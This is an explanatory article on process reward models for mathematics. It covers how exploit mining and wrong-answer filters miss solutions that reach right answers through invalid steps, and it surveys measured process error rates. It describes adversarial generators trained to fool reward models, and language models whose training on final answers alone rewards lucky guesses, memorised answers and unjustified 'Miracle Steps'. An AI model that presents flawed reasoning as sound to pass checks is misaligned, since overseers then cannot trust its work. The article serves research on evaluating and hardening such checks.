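# How exploit mining for process reward models misses right answers reached by flawed reasoning

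## What is exploit mining, and how can an invalid step lead to a right answer?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score the correctness of each step in a written solution. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where language models write out their working before they state an answer. In exploit mining, developers try to improve a PRM by searching for bad solutions that it scores highly, labelling them as bad, and retraining the PRM with these examples included. Many mining procedures recognise a bad solution only by its wrong final answer, which a program can detect by comparing it with a stored reference answer. These procedures miss every solution that reaches the right answer by invalid steps.

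### How a PRM scores a solution

A PRM needs a solution split into steps, and where to split it is partly a convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper that prompted much of the later work on PRMs, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line. The PRM reads the problem and the solution through a given step, then outputs a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as the probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model, by contrast, gives one score to the whole solution, and developers usually train it only on whether the final answer was right.

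Training a PRM requires labelled steps. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions. Their labellers stopped at the first invalid step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error, and they explain why later steps are awkward to label. If a step finds x = 2 where the true value is 3, the steps after it may follow the rules of algebra perfectly but still build on the wrong value, so whether they are correct is debatable. They list four kinds of error that make a step invalid: wrong calculations, faulty deductions or unwarranted assumptions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity.

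Human labels are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo step labels instead. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the completions reach the reference answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft label, which is the share of completions that reach the reference answer, from a hard label, which is 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 otherwise.

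To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number, generally by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If a PRM scores three steps 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, the product is 0.513 and the minimum is 0.60. The product penalises length. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67, although the minimum is 0.98 in both cases. In practice the choice seems to matter little. When Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick one solution out of 1,860 for each test problem, the pick had the right answer on 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Under either rule, the combined score cannot exceed the score of the weakest step, so a flawed solution scores high only if the PRM gave the invalid step a high score.

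Developers use these totals to choose among solutions. In best-of-N, a model writes N complete solutions and the one with the highest score becomes the output. Step-level search uses the PRM while the solution is still being written. The model proposes several possible next steps, the PRM scores each partial solution, and the search extends the high-scoring ones and drops the rest. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One is a form of beam search that keeps several separate branches and looks a few steps ahead before scoring them. The other is Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely explored. Because all these methods favour whatever the PRM scores highest, they also favour any bad solution that the PRM overrates.

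### Exploits and the mining loop

An exploit is a solution that the PRM scores highly even though it contains an invalid step. Lightman and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly counts 30 possible outcomes, but it then claims that five of them are favourable, one for each colour, and answers 1/6. The PRM did not detect this error. Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice sent over, so ten outcomes are favourable and the correct answer is 1/3.

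Exploit mining collects such cases in bulk, in a loop of four moves:

1. A language model generates many solutions to each problem.
2. The current PRM ranks them, and developers keep those near the top.
3. People, a judge model (a language model with instructions to check a solution step by step) or an automatic rule label the solutions that remain, ideally down to the first error.
4. Developers add the labelled solutions to the training data and retrain the PRM, after which the loop can start again.

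A negative is a training example with a step labeled "incorrect". Ranking by the PRM discards errors that the PRM already detects and leaves the hard negatives, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes as plausible but invalid continuations that can confuse the reward model. Lightman and colleagues ran a loop of this sort on what they called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions.

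A more recent variant trains a second model to produce the exploits. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a generator rewrites a correct step from a textbook solution. It receives +1 if the new step is incorrect and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is incorrect and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Training alternates between the two models, so that the errors get subtler as the PRM improves. An algorithm determines whether the rewritten step is correct by comparing it with the reference solution, without using the final answer. The drawback is that errors made by altering textbook steps may differ from the mistakes a model makes when it solves a problem on its own.

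Loops that work with complete solutions often apply a wrong-answer filter before labelling, which keeps only solutions whose final answer doesn't match the reference. The filter is justified because valid steps lead from true premises to a true conclusion, so a wrong answer proves that at least one step is invalid. If the PRM scored the whole solution highly, it must have misjudged that step. But a right answer doesn't show whether the steps are valid.

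| | Every step valid | At least one step invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer right** | Sound solution | Flawed right-answer solution. **The wrong-answer filter never collects it, however highly the PRM scores it.** |
| **Final answer wrong** | Nearly empty; for example, a correct answer that the automatic grader failed to recognise | Ordinary wrong-answer solution. The filter collects it. |

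The lower left cell is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that fell into it, which made up less than 1% of their material. The upper right cell is larger, and it grows as the problems get harder.

### The same invalid step with two outcomes

Suppose a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. The answer is right. If it reduces 13/39 the same way, it strikes out the two 3s and gets 1/9, which is wrong because 13/39 equals 1/3. The step is invalid in both solutions, because cancelling works for common factors, not shared digits. If the PRM scores that step highly each time, both solutions are exploits, but a filter that collects wrong answers finds only the second.

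Monte Carlo step labels go wrong on the same example. Almost any completion that starts from "16/64 = 1/4" will end at 1/4, so the step gets a label close to 1. Completions from "13/39 = 1/9" will mostly end at 1/9, so that step gets a label close to 0. The PRM is then trained on labels that mark the same move correct in one place and incorrect in another. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo labels produced weaker PRMs than labels from humans or a judge model, and gives as one reason that completions can reach correct answers from incorrect steps.

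How often does striking digits work? Write the fraction so that its numerator has the digits a and b and its denominator the digits b and c. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, give the condition under which removing b leaves the value unchanged, which for ordinary decimal numbers is

(10a + b) × c = a × (10b + c).

For 16/64 both sides equal 64. For 13/39 the left side is 117 and the right side is 39. Of the 720 ways to choose three non-zero digits that are not all the same, only four satisfy the equation, giving 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

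So a wrong-answer filter would catch this habit on almost every fraction, and the PRM could learn from those cases that the move is invalid wherever it occurs. The filter is less useful for errors that usually leave the answer correct, because a set of wrong-answer solutions will contain few examples of them.

### Routes to a right answer by bad steps

Researchers commonly call solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning "false positives", because they pass the answer check when they should not. Lightman and colleagues use the term this way in their main text, but in an appendix they use it for solutions whose errors the PRM did not detect, including the Alice and Bob solution, which has a wrong answer.

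The simplest way for an invalid step to lead to a right answer is a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reproduces a model's solution to one that asks which of five decimals does not round to 65.14. The solution lists possible roundings for each option. By that list, the answer should be 65.141, which it rounds to "65.1 or 65.15". But the solution gives 65.1339999, which happens to be correct.

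Errors can also cancel. In a word problem from the same paper, Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model works out that 120 pages remain. It then subtracts the wrong way round to get 60 − 90 = −30 pages for the past hour, drops the minus sign without comment, and divides 120 by 30 to get the right answer, four hours. A single error can also leave the final answer correct if the question removes its effect. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that finds x = −5 instead of 5, for a question that asks only for the absolute value of x.

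A third route is an unproved assumption that happens to hold. A model asked for the largest possible area of a triangle may assume that the triangle is equilateral, and in the case Mang and colleagues describe, the largest triangle is equilateral. It may divide by x without checking that x is not zero, which causes no error because x turns out to be 2. Or it may test a rule on a few numbers and declare it true for all of them. A wrong-answer filter is probably less likely to expose assumptions like these than digit striking, because a guess at symmetry or a simple pattern is often right.

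The last route is a skipped derivation, where the model breaks off its working and states the correct result anyway. Mang and colleagues call these jumps "Miracle Steps". In one of their examples, a model must find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks the pair only for n = 1 but asserts that it works for every n. It also miscalculates an expression, but this doesn't affect the answer.

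To find out where the correct result comes from in such cases, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely candidates. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. The share was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, and 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solutions that reached the right answer. They take this as a sign that the model has memorized some answers from its training data, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Sixty-four is also a large number of candidates, so the right answer can be among them even if the model hasn't memorized it.

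No single type of flaw seems to dominate. Mang and colleagues classified 131 flawed solutions with right answers by hand, using six categories. The largest was the unchecked condition, such as the division by x, with 34 cases. Numerical coincidences, for which their example is 16/64, accounted for 22, and Miracle Steps for 21. All of these solutions came from one small model whose training rewarded only right final answers, so the mix may well differ elsewhere.

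Researchers also define the category differently. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer, whereas Mang and colleagues put such errors in a separate category. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is stricter still, and instructs a judge model to count a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported. The solution with x = −5 could pass as sound under the first rule, but would be a flawed right-answer solution under the other two.

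## Why do mining loops collect wrong-answer solutions?

The wrong-answer filter goes back to Lightman and colleagues, who used it to collect PRM800K, their public dataset of step labels. Labels on solutions with obvious mistakes were less useful, so they looked for an easy way to find solutions that the PRM had scored too highly.

### The loop behind PRM800K

Labelling took place in two phases. In the first, a language model proposed several alternatives for each step of a solution, and labellers marked them. The solution then continued from a step marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If all the proposals were bad, labellers could write their own step. This phase was slow, because many alternatives repeated each other and some solutions ran on through reasonable steps that made little progress. It produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

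In the second phase, the developers switched to complete solutions and worked in ten rounds. In each round, a fixed model wrote N solutions to every problem, and the best PRM so far ranked them. The developers sent the top K solutions with wrong final answers to labellers, who marked the steps in order and stopped at the first one they marked negative. The developers then retrained the PRM with the latest labels before the next round. They tried keeping K solutions per problem and K across the whole dataset. The second option lets some problems supply more solutions than others. Labelling cost too much for them to compare such choices at full scale.

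The two phases produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The developers then removed quality-control items and steps that labellers had been unable to judge, which left the 800,000 or so labels that they used for training. An appendix shows how the balance changed between phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

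Most solutions in the first phase ended correctly because the procedure steered them around bad steps. The second phase had few correct solutions, some added by hand by the developers and others let through by mistake by the automatic grader. It is unclear from the appendix whether a right final answer was enough for a solution to count as correct. Either way, PRM800K probably contains few solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, because the first phase built its solutions from steps that labellers had approved, and the second dropped most right-answer solutions before anyone read them.

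The share of correct steps rose in the second phase even though most of the solutions were wrong. Labellers marked every valid step before the first error, so a wrong-answer solution could supply many positive labels but only one negative label.

### What a wrong answer proves

Lightman and colleagues expected to learn more from high-scoring wrong-answer solutions because the wrong answer already shows, before anyone labels the steps, that the PRM misjudged a step. When the answer is right, someone has to check the whole solution to find out whether the PRM made a mistake.

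The difference in cost can be large. Suppose that solutions have L steps, that the first error comes on average at step k, and that a share p of right-answer solutions contain an invalid step. With wrong-answer solutions, labellers mark k steps for each negative they find. With right-answer solutions, they must also read through the sound ones to the end, so one negative costs on average

k + L × (1 − p) / p

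step labels. If solutions have 12 steps and the first error comes at step 6, a wrong-answer solution yields a negative for 6 labels. If one right-answer solution in ten is flawed, a negative from that group costs 6 + 12 × 9 = 114 labels, 19 times as many. If half of them are flawed, the cost falls to 18 labels. The case for the filter is therefore strongest where flawed right-answer solutions are rare.

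Labels on sound solutions have some use, because a PRM also needs positive examples. But wrong-answer solutions already supply plenty of those, as the 74.1% in the table shows.

Right-answer solutions are probably also harder to check. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer, but not a worked solution. Labellers therefore knew that a solution with a different answer contained an error and could keep looking until they found it, but they had no such hint when the answers matched.

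### The evidence that selection helps

Lightman and colleagues tested a version of this strategy on smaller models, with their large PRM labelling the steps in place of humans. They first trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution to each problem. They then used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem and chose a training set from these. The wrong-answer solutions that the selector scored highest made up 80% of the set. The other 20% were the highest-scoring solutions among the rest, whatever their final answer. The large PRM counted a step as incorrect if it gave more than a 20% probability to a negative label.

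"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained small PRMs on sets of different sizes and measured how often each picked a solution with the right answer from 500 candidates. By comparing the slopes of the fitted lines, it estimated that labelling mostly convincing wrong-answer solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling a uniform sample. The largest set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. The paper suggests that this set lacked variety, because 200 is a large part of a pool of 1,000.

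The figure of 2.6 supports the strategy as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the wrong-answer filter contributes. The selected solutions had higher scores than the uniform sample, and more of them had wrong answers. A fairer test of the filter would compare the selected set with one chosen by score alone. The measure of success also favours the filter, because it doesn't penalise a PRM for picking a flawed solution with the right answer.

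The 20% share could have included right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning. Lightman and colleagues added it to keep the dataset from leaning too heavily towards wrong answers, and they didn't study how many of these solutions it contained or what the small PRMs learned from them. The large PRM might have missed the flaws anyway, since it had learned mostly from wrong-answer solutions. Any flawed step it missed would have been labelled correct in the training data.

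"Let's Verify Step by Step" also reports an attempt to retrain the selector as labels accumulated, which is how the PRM800K loop works. The process was unstable for reasons the researchers couldn't diagnose, and the resulting models were no better than those from a fixed selector. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for it.

### How newer pipelines define failure

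Whether a flawed right-answer solution counts as a failure depends partly on what developers want a PRM's score to measure. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, distinguish PRMs that estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from PRMs that judge whether each step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and adopts step correctness. When a model reaches "16/64 = 1/4" by flawed reasoning, a high score is accurate as a forecast of the final answer, so there is no failure to collect, but it is a mistake as a judgment of the step. Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 use both definitions, and it is hard to say which is more common.

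#### Failure by the final answer

The final answer mattered more once developers replaced human labels with Monte Carlo step labels. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe OmegaPRM, a method they used to collect over 1.5 million labels. Citing the "convincing wrong-answer" rule, they prioritised solutions that reach a wrong answer from a point where most completions succeed.

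OmegaPRM finds the first error in a solution by binary search. It cuts the solution in the middle and has a language model complete the first half several times. If at least one completion reaches the reference answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. Otherwise, it moves to the first half. In one example from the paper, the completions succeed 25% of the time after step 4, 50% after step 6 and never after step 7, so OmegaPRM labels step 7 incorrect. A solution of 16 steps needs about four such checks instead of 16.

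This search is poorly suited to finding flaws in a solution that reaches the right answer. It looks for the point after which no completion succeeds, and a right-answer solution often has no such point. Luo and colleagues state that the method assumes there are no false positives.

The approach has spread widely. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists related tree-search methods for program code and for mathematics problems with images. *Dyve* (2025) uses the same binary search, and *MM-PRM* (2025) calls tree search the most effective recent strategy for producing step labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) criticises earlier pipelines for using a fixed search procedure, but it still rates a partial solution by how often its completions reach the right answer.

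Monte Carlo labels were still a standard point of comparison in October 2026, when *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) trained a baseline PRM with each step labeled by the share of eight completions that succeed. Its tasks include yes-or-no logic questions. On those, a model that guessed after an invalid step would still be right about half the time, so the step would get a label of about 0.5.

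*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter form of the rule to a game between two models. One model alters a correct step, and a critic, which writes a short assessment instead of a score, tries to detect the error. The altered step counts as incorrect only if at least 75% of completions from the original step succeeded and none from the altered step do. Chen and colleagues chose this test because judge models are biased and human labeling is laborious. But the test rejects any error from which a completion can still reach the right answer. The model that alters steps is also penalized when its change fails to lower the success rate, so training steers it away from errors that still allow right answers, which a wrong-answer filter already misses.

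Some stress tests of PRMs also depend on the final answer. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) count an edit as an exploit only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one while the PRM's score rises.

#### Failure by the step, or by both

Other pipelines combine the two definitions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* first generates Monte Carlo labels, which mark a step as incorrect only if all eight completions fail. A judge model then checks the same solutions step by step, and the pipeline keeps only the solutions on which the two sets of labels agree.

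Suppose a solution reaches the right answer through an invalid step. If completions from that step still reach the right answer, Monte Carlo estimation labels the step correct. If the judge model detects the flaw, the labels disagree and the filter drops the solution. This prevents the PRM from learning that the step is correct, but it also discards a negative example. If the judge model misses the flaw, the labels agree and the invalid step enters the training data as correct.

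*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) also uses both definitions of failure, altered reasoning in one test and wrong final answers in another.

A few methods don't rely on the final answer. Juneja and colleagues compare an altered step with the textbook step, and explicitly reject the assumption that a right answer implies right steps. Duan and colleagues select solutions that the PRM is uncertain about, then have a judge model label the steps up to the first error.

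*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* uses a definition of validity that depends on the order of the steps. Its training data pairs a correct next step with a later step from the same solution, which counts as a negative because it comes too early. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, even a correct root would count as invalid if it appeared before the working that leads to it.

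Even when a pipeline defines failure by the step, its data may already have been filtered for wrong answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* starts from about 26,000 pairs of good and bad steps in PRM800K, and Chen and colleagues used PRM800K to train the first versions of both their models. About 95% of PRM800K comes from its second phase, so most of its bad steps come from solutions with wrong answers.

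## How often do right answers rest on invalid steps?

The share of right-answer solutions that contain an invalid step, called the process error rate, ranges from under 4% to 100% in published results. Much of this spread comes from differences in problem difficulty and in how strictly graders define an invalid step.

### Rates on four problem sets

In ProcessBench, experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics found an invalid step in 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open-source models from the Qwen and Llama families write the solutions, with no reward model choosing among them. The problems came from four public sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (school competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems).

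The Qwen team at Alibaba, which built ProcessBench, separately checked a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The team sampled eight solutions to each problem, randomly selected solutions with right answers and annotated them by hand.

| Problem set | Flawed right-answer solutions in ProcessBench | ProcessBench rate | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rate |
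|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 | 32.2% | 27.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 | 51.8% | 43.4% |

Both sets of figures rise steeply with problem difficulty. The gap on GSM8K means little, since seven cases out of 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 7%. On the other three datasets, the single model has the lower rate. This could be because it specialises in mathematics, or because the team drew its solutions at random instead of balancing them across generators. The two measurements aren't fully independent, because several authors worked on both and probably applied similar standards for what counts as an error.

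At the ProcessBench rates, a labeller would read about 28 sound right-answer solutions on GSM8K for every flawed one, and about one on Omni-MATH.

### Why harder problems have higher rates

Solution length explains little of the increase, although longer solutions offer more chances to make a mistake. Solutions in ProcessBench average about five steps on GSM8K and about eight on Omni-MATH. If the chance of an error per step were the same on both, the 3.5% rate on GSM8K would rise to only about 5.5% on Omni-MATH, a tenth of the measured rate.

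A better explanation is that sound solutions become scarce. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, describe a model by how often its reasoning is correct and how often correct and incorrect reasoning each lead to the right answer. Suppose that a share s of solutions are sound and always end correctly, and that flawed solutions reach the right answer with probability b. The process error rate is then

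(1 − s) × b / (s + (1 − s) × b).

If b = 0.1, one flawed solution in ten reaches the right answer. The process error rate is then about 1% when 90% of solutions are sound, 9% when half are sound, and 47% when only 10% are sound. Flawed solutions make up a larger share of the right answers on hard problems because there are fewer sound solutions, even though a flawed solution is as likely to reach the right answer on a hard problem as on an easy one.

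The value of b may also rise with difficulty, because many olympiad problems have an answer that is easier to guess than to prove.

By this formula, weaker models should have higher rates, because fewer of their solutions are sound. Yet Zheng and colleagues found no generator with a notably worse rate than the others. Every generator had higher rates on harder problems. Weaker models may not stand out because they mostly get the easier problems in a set right, and sound reasoning is more common on those problems. The comparison is also coarse. Zheng and colleagues left the least accurate models out of the two olympiad-level sets, where eight generators supplied about 60 right-answer solutions each. With samples of that size, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

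### How the sampling affects the figures

By design, half the solutions in ProcessBench reach the right answer and half don't. This doesn't distort the process error rate, which is calculated only from right-answer solutions, but it means the dataset can't be used to estimate how common flawed right-answer solutions are in a model's overall output. If a model gets the right answer on 20% of problems and half of those solutions are flawed, the flawed right-answer solutions make up 10% of its output. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, they make up 26%.

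Zheng and colleagues also balanced the solutions across generators so that neither the strongest nor the weakest models dominated. A random draw of right answers would have included more from the strong models. The balancing probably changed the totals only slightly, since no generator had a notably higher rate of right answers with invalid steps.

The discarded solutions could affect the rate more. Three experts first checked each solution, and up to two more were added if they disagreed. Solutions on which no three experts gave the same verdict were dropped, which removed about 30% of them. If the same share of right-answer solutions was dropped on Omni-MATH, the rate of flawed reasoning among them before discarding could have been anywhere from 36%, if every discarded solution was sound, to 66%, if every one was flawed.

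The true figure is more likely to be in the upper part of that range. The first three experts agreed on 80% of the Omni-MATH solutions that ended up labelled sound, but on only 48% of those labelled as containing an error, partly because agreeing on an error meant choosing the same step. Flawed solutions were therefore probably more likely to be dropped. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they may have discarded some especially hard problems and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

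The way solutions are combined can also change the rate. ProcessBench pools all right-answer solutions, while Wen and colleagues calculate the share for each problem and then average the shares. Suppose a model finds 64 right answers to an easy problem, all by sound reasoning, and two right answers to a hard one, both by flawed reasoning. The pooled process error rate is 2 out of 66, or 3%, while the average over the two problems is 50%. The pooled rate is closer to what a developer would find by drawing right-answer solutions at random, and the average is closer to what they would find by drawing the same number from each problem.

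### What counts as an invalid step

Zheng and colleagues counted missing justifications as errors but didn't record the type of each error, so it is unclear how far the ProcessBench rates would fall if only false statements counted.

Mang and colleagues collected 131 flawed solutions from one small model. Of these, 34 left a condition unchecked, 21 generalised from a few examples and 18 relied on an unproved assumption. In these 73 cases, or 56% of the total, the main fault was a true claim that the model hadn't justified. As a rough guide, if the flaws on Omni-MATH had the same mix, counting only false statements would lower its rate from 51.8% to about 23%.

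*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) separates the kinds of flaw more clearly. It introduced IneqMath, a benchmark for which olympiad medallists wrote 200 new problems. Each problem requires either finding the largest or smallest constant that keeps an inequality true or choosing the relation, such as ≥ or <, that holds between two expressions. Sheng and colleagues ran 29 models on these problems and used four judge models to check the steps, each for one type of flaw.

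| Type of flaw | Average share of solutions with the flaw |
|---|---|
| Miscalculation | 6.8% |
| Unjustified rounding | 26.9% |
| General claim based on a few examples | 59.7% |
| Gap in the logic | 85.0% |

These shares cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they aren't process error rates. But they show how much the definition matters, since a grader looking for logical gaps would fault most solutions, while one looking only for miscalculations would fault about one in fifteen. The lowest figure, for miscalculations, is also the least certain because its judge matched human labels only 71% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% for the other three judges.

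On average, the models answered 43.0% of the problems correctly, but only 5.0% of their solutions also passed all four step checks. About 88% of the right answers therefore came from solutions with at least one flaw. Lucky choices among the listed relations can't be the main cause, because the rate was 86% on the questions that list relations and 91% on the questions about constants, which have no options.

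A model can answer the second type of question correctly without a complete proof. To find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b, it can try a = b = 1, see that C can't exceed 2, and answer 2. That is correct, but the trial only rules out larger constants. The model still has to prove that the inequality holds with C = 2 for every other pair of positive numbers.

Even a textbook solution can fail a strict test. Sheng and colleagues print a worked solution from their training data that proves a certain expression is never less than 3√2/2, then gives this value as the largest possible constant. To rule out a larger constant, the solution also needs to show that the expression can equal 3√2/2, and it doesn't. The expression does equal 3√2/2 when all three variables are 1/2, and many mathematicians would leave that check to the reader.

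Long solutions are also harder to grade because models trained to reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and correct it. A grader that stops at the first error counts such a solution as flawed even when the final argument is sound. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labels that distinguish errors that carry over into later steps from errors that the model corrects on reflection. Some companies hide their models' full reasoning, so graders can assess only the write-up that the user receives.

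A judge model's verdict on a solution can vary from one run to the next. Wen and colleagues ran theirs several times on each solution and reported results under three rules, accepting a solution if any run, most runs or all runs approved it. If a judge model approves a borderline solution 80% of the time, the probability that the solution passes with three independent runs is 99% under the first rule, 90% under the second and 51% under the third.

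### Have reasoning models lowered the rate?

The models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions date from 2024. Since then, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering, often with reinforcement learning that rewards right final answers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have checked these newer models' reasoning, mostly on hard problems.

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) used human graders to check models' solutions to 146 olympiad-style problems that ask for a definite answer. The models got 80.1% of the problems right, but only about half of those right answers came from sound reasoning. On problems from one of the three sources, all 13 right answers came from flawed reasoning.

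The highest rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers come from Mahdavi and colleagues, who graded solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2009 and 2023. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites their results. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. None of the right answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had a fully correct solution.

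Mang and colleagues tested leading models on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Human experts did the checking at this stage.

| Study | Problems | Checked by | Process error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | 200 olympiad-level inequalities | Judge models | o1 87%, o4-mini 76%, o3 43% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 455 olympiad shortlist problems | Humans | DeepSeek R1 100%, o1 87.5%, o3-mini 85.7% |
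| *Right Is Not Enough* | 146 olympiad-style problems | Humans | 50%, all models together |
| Mang and colleagues | 32 questions chosen for flawed right answers | Humans | o4-mini 48%, Claude Sonnet 4 42%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 30%, GPT-5 14% |

The rates for Sheng and colleagues are calculated from their published accuracies. These rows cannot be compared directly with ProcessBench because the problems and standards differ, and none gives a new rate for GSM8K or MATH as a whole. So there is no clean measurement of how the rate has changed since 2024.

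Comparisons between models on the same test are more useful, and they suggest that the rate has fallen for the strongest models. On IneqMath, o3 had half the rate of o1, an earlier model from the same company. On the questions that Mang and colleagues selected, GPT-5 had less than a third of the rate of o4-mini. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also finds that the gap between right answers and sound reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models, although an earlier study found that the gap grew with model size.

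Each of these comparisons has weaknesses. Sheng and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (word fragments), which probably cut off some solutions, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7% of the problems correctly. With a higher limit, o3 solved about 31% of the problems with a right answer and no detected flaw, up from 21%, so its process error rate under normal conditions may differ from the one in the table. The 14% for GPT-5 comes from four flawed solutions out of 29, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 31%. Mahdavi and colleagues' figures may also come from few right answers, since 12.5% is one in eight and o3-mini's 14.3% share of sound solutions is one in seven.

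The questions in the last row also disadvantage the models, because Mang and colleagues chose questions that had misled a weaker model. The rates for all four models would probably be lower on a random sample of competition problems.

Relying on judge models is less of a problem for averages than for single solutions. Sheng and colleagues found that one judge model assessing solutions as a whole agreed poorly with human graders. Splitting the task among specialised judges brought the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, to 0.93 out of 1. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 proofs by 14 models. The two sets of average grades per model had correlations of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends human checks where individual grades need to be accurate. A judge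 model may therefore be good enough to estimate a process error rate but still mislabel many of the solutions that a developer wants to use as negatives.

Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using rewards for right final answers only, and had a smaller model judge its solutions during training. The share of right-answer solutions with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps, on both easy and hard problems, but it rose slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training problems correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

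They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this kind of training makes sound reasoning more common. The proof relies on flawed solutions getting less reward on average than sound ones, because many of them have wrong answers. But a flawed solution with the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Training can therefore increase b as well as s in the formula above, so the proof doesn't guarantee a lower process error rate. Wen and colleagues accept that training could reinforce a flawed habit that happens to produce right answers, and Mang and colleagues expect the same of memorised answers.

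## Do best-of-N selection and tree search remove these solutions?

Selection with a reward model can lower the share of solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, but it has not removed them in the tests that people have checked by hand. The ones a PRM still selects are exploits that the wrong-answer filter misses.

### Human checks of selected solutions

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they had people read the solutions that several selection methods picked. The solutions came from six open models: three general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and three specialised Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The problems were 100 random ones each from MATH and Omni-MATH, and all 90 from the 2022 to 2024 rounds of AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

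For complete solutions, a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored up to 256 samples, and either best-of-N or weighted voting selected the output. Weighted voting adds up the scores of samples that share a final answer, picks the answer with the highest total, and outputs the highest-scoring sample with that answer.

A PRM with 7 billion parameters guided two kinds of step-level tree search. Diverse verifier tree search, the beam search with separate branches, used 64 branches when N was 256 and considered four next steps for each. Monte Carlo tree search also considered four next steps at a time and went no deeper than 40 steps.

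The study compares automatic accuracy, which counts every right answer, with manual accuracy, which counts only right answers in which the annotators found no flawed reasoning. Both generally rose with N under every method, but a gap remained between them. Wang and colleagues conclude that extra sampling does not effectively reduce the problem.
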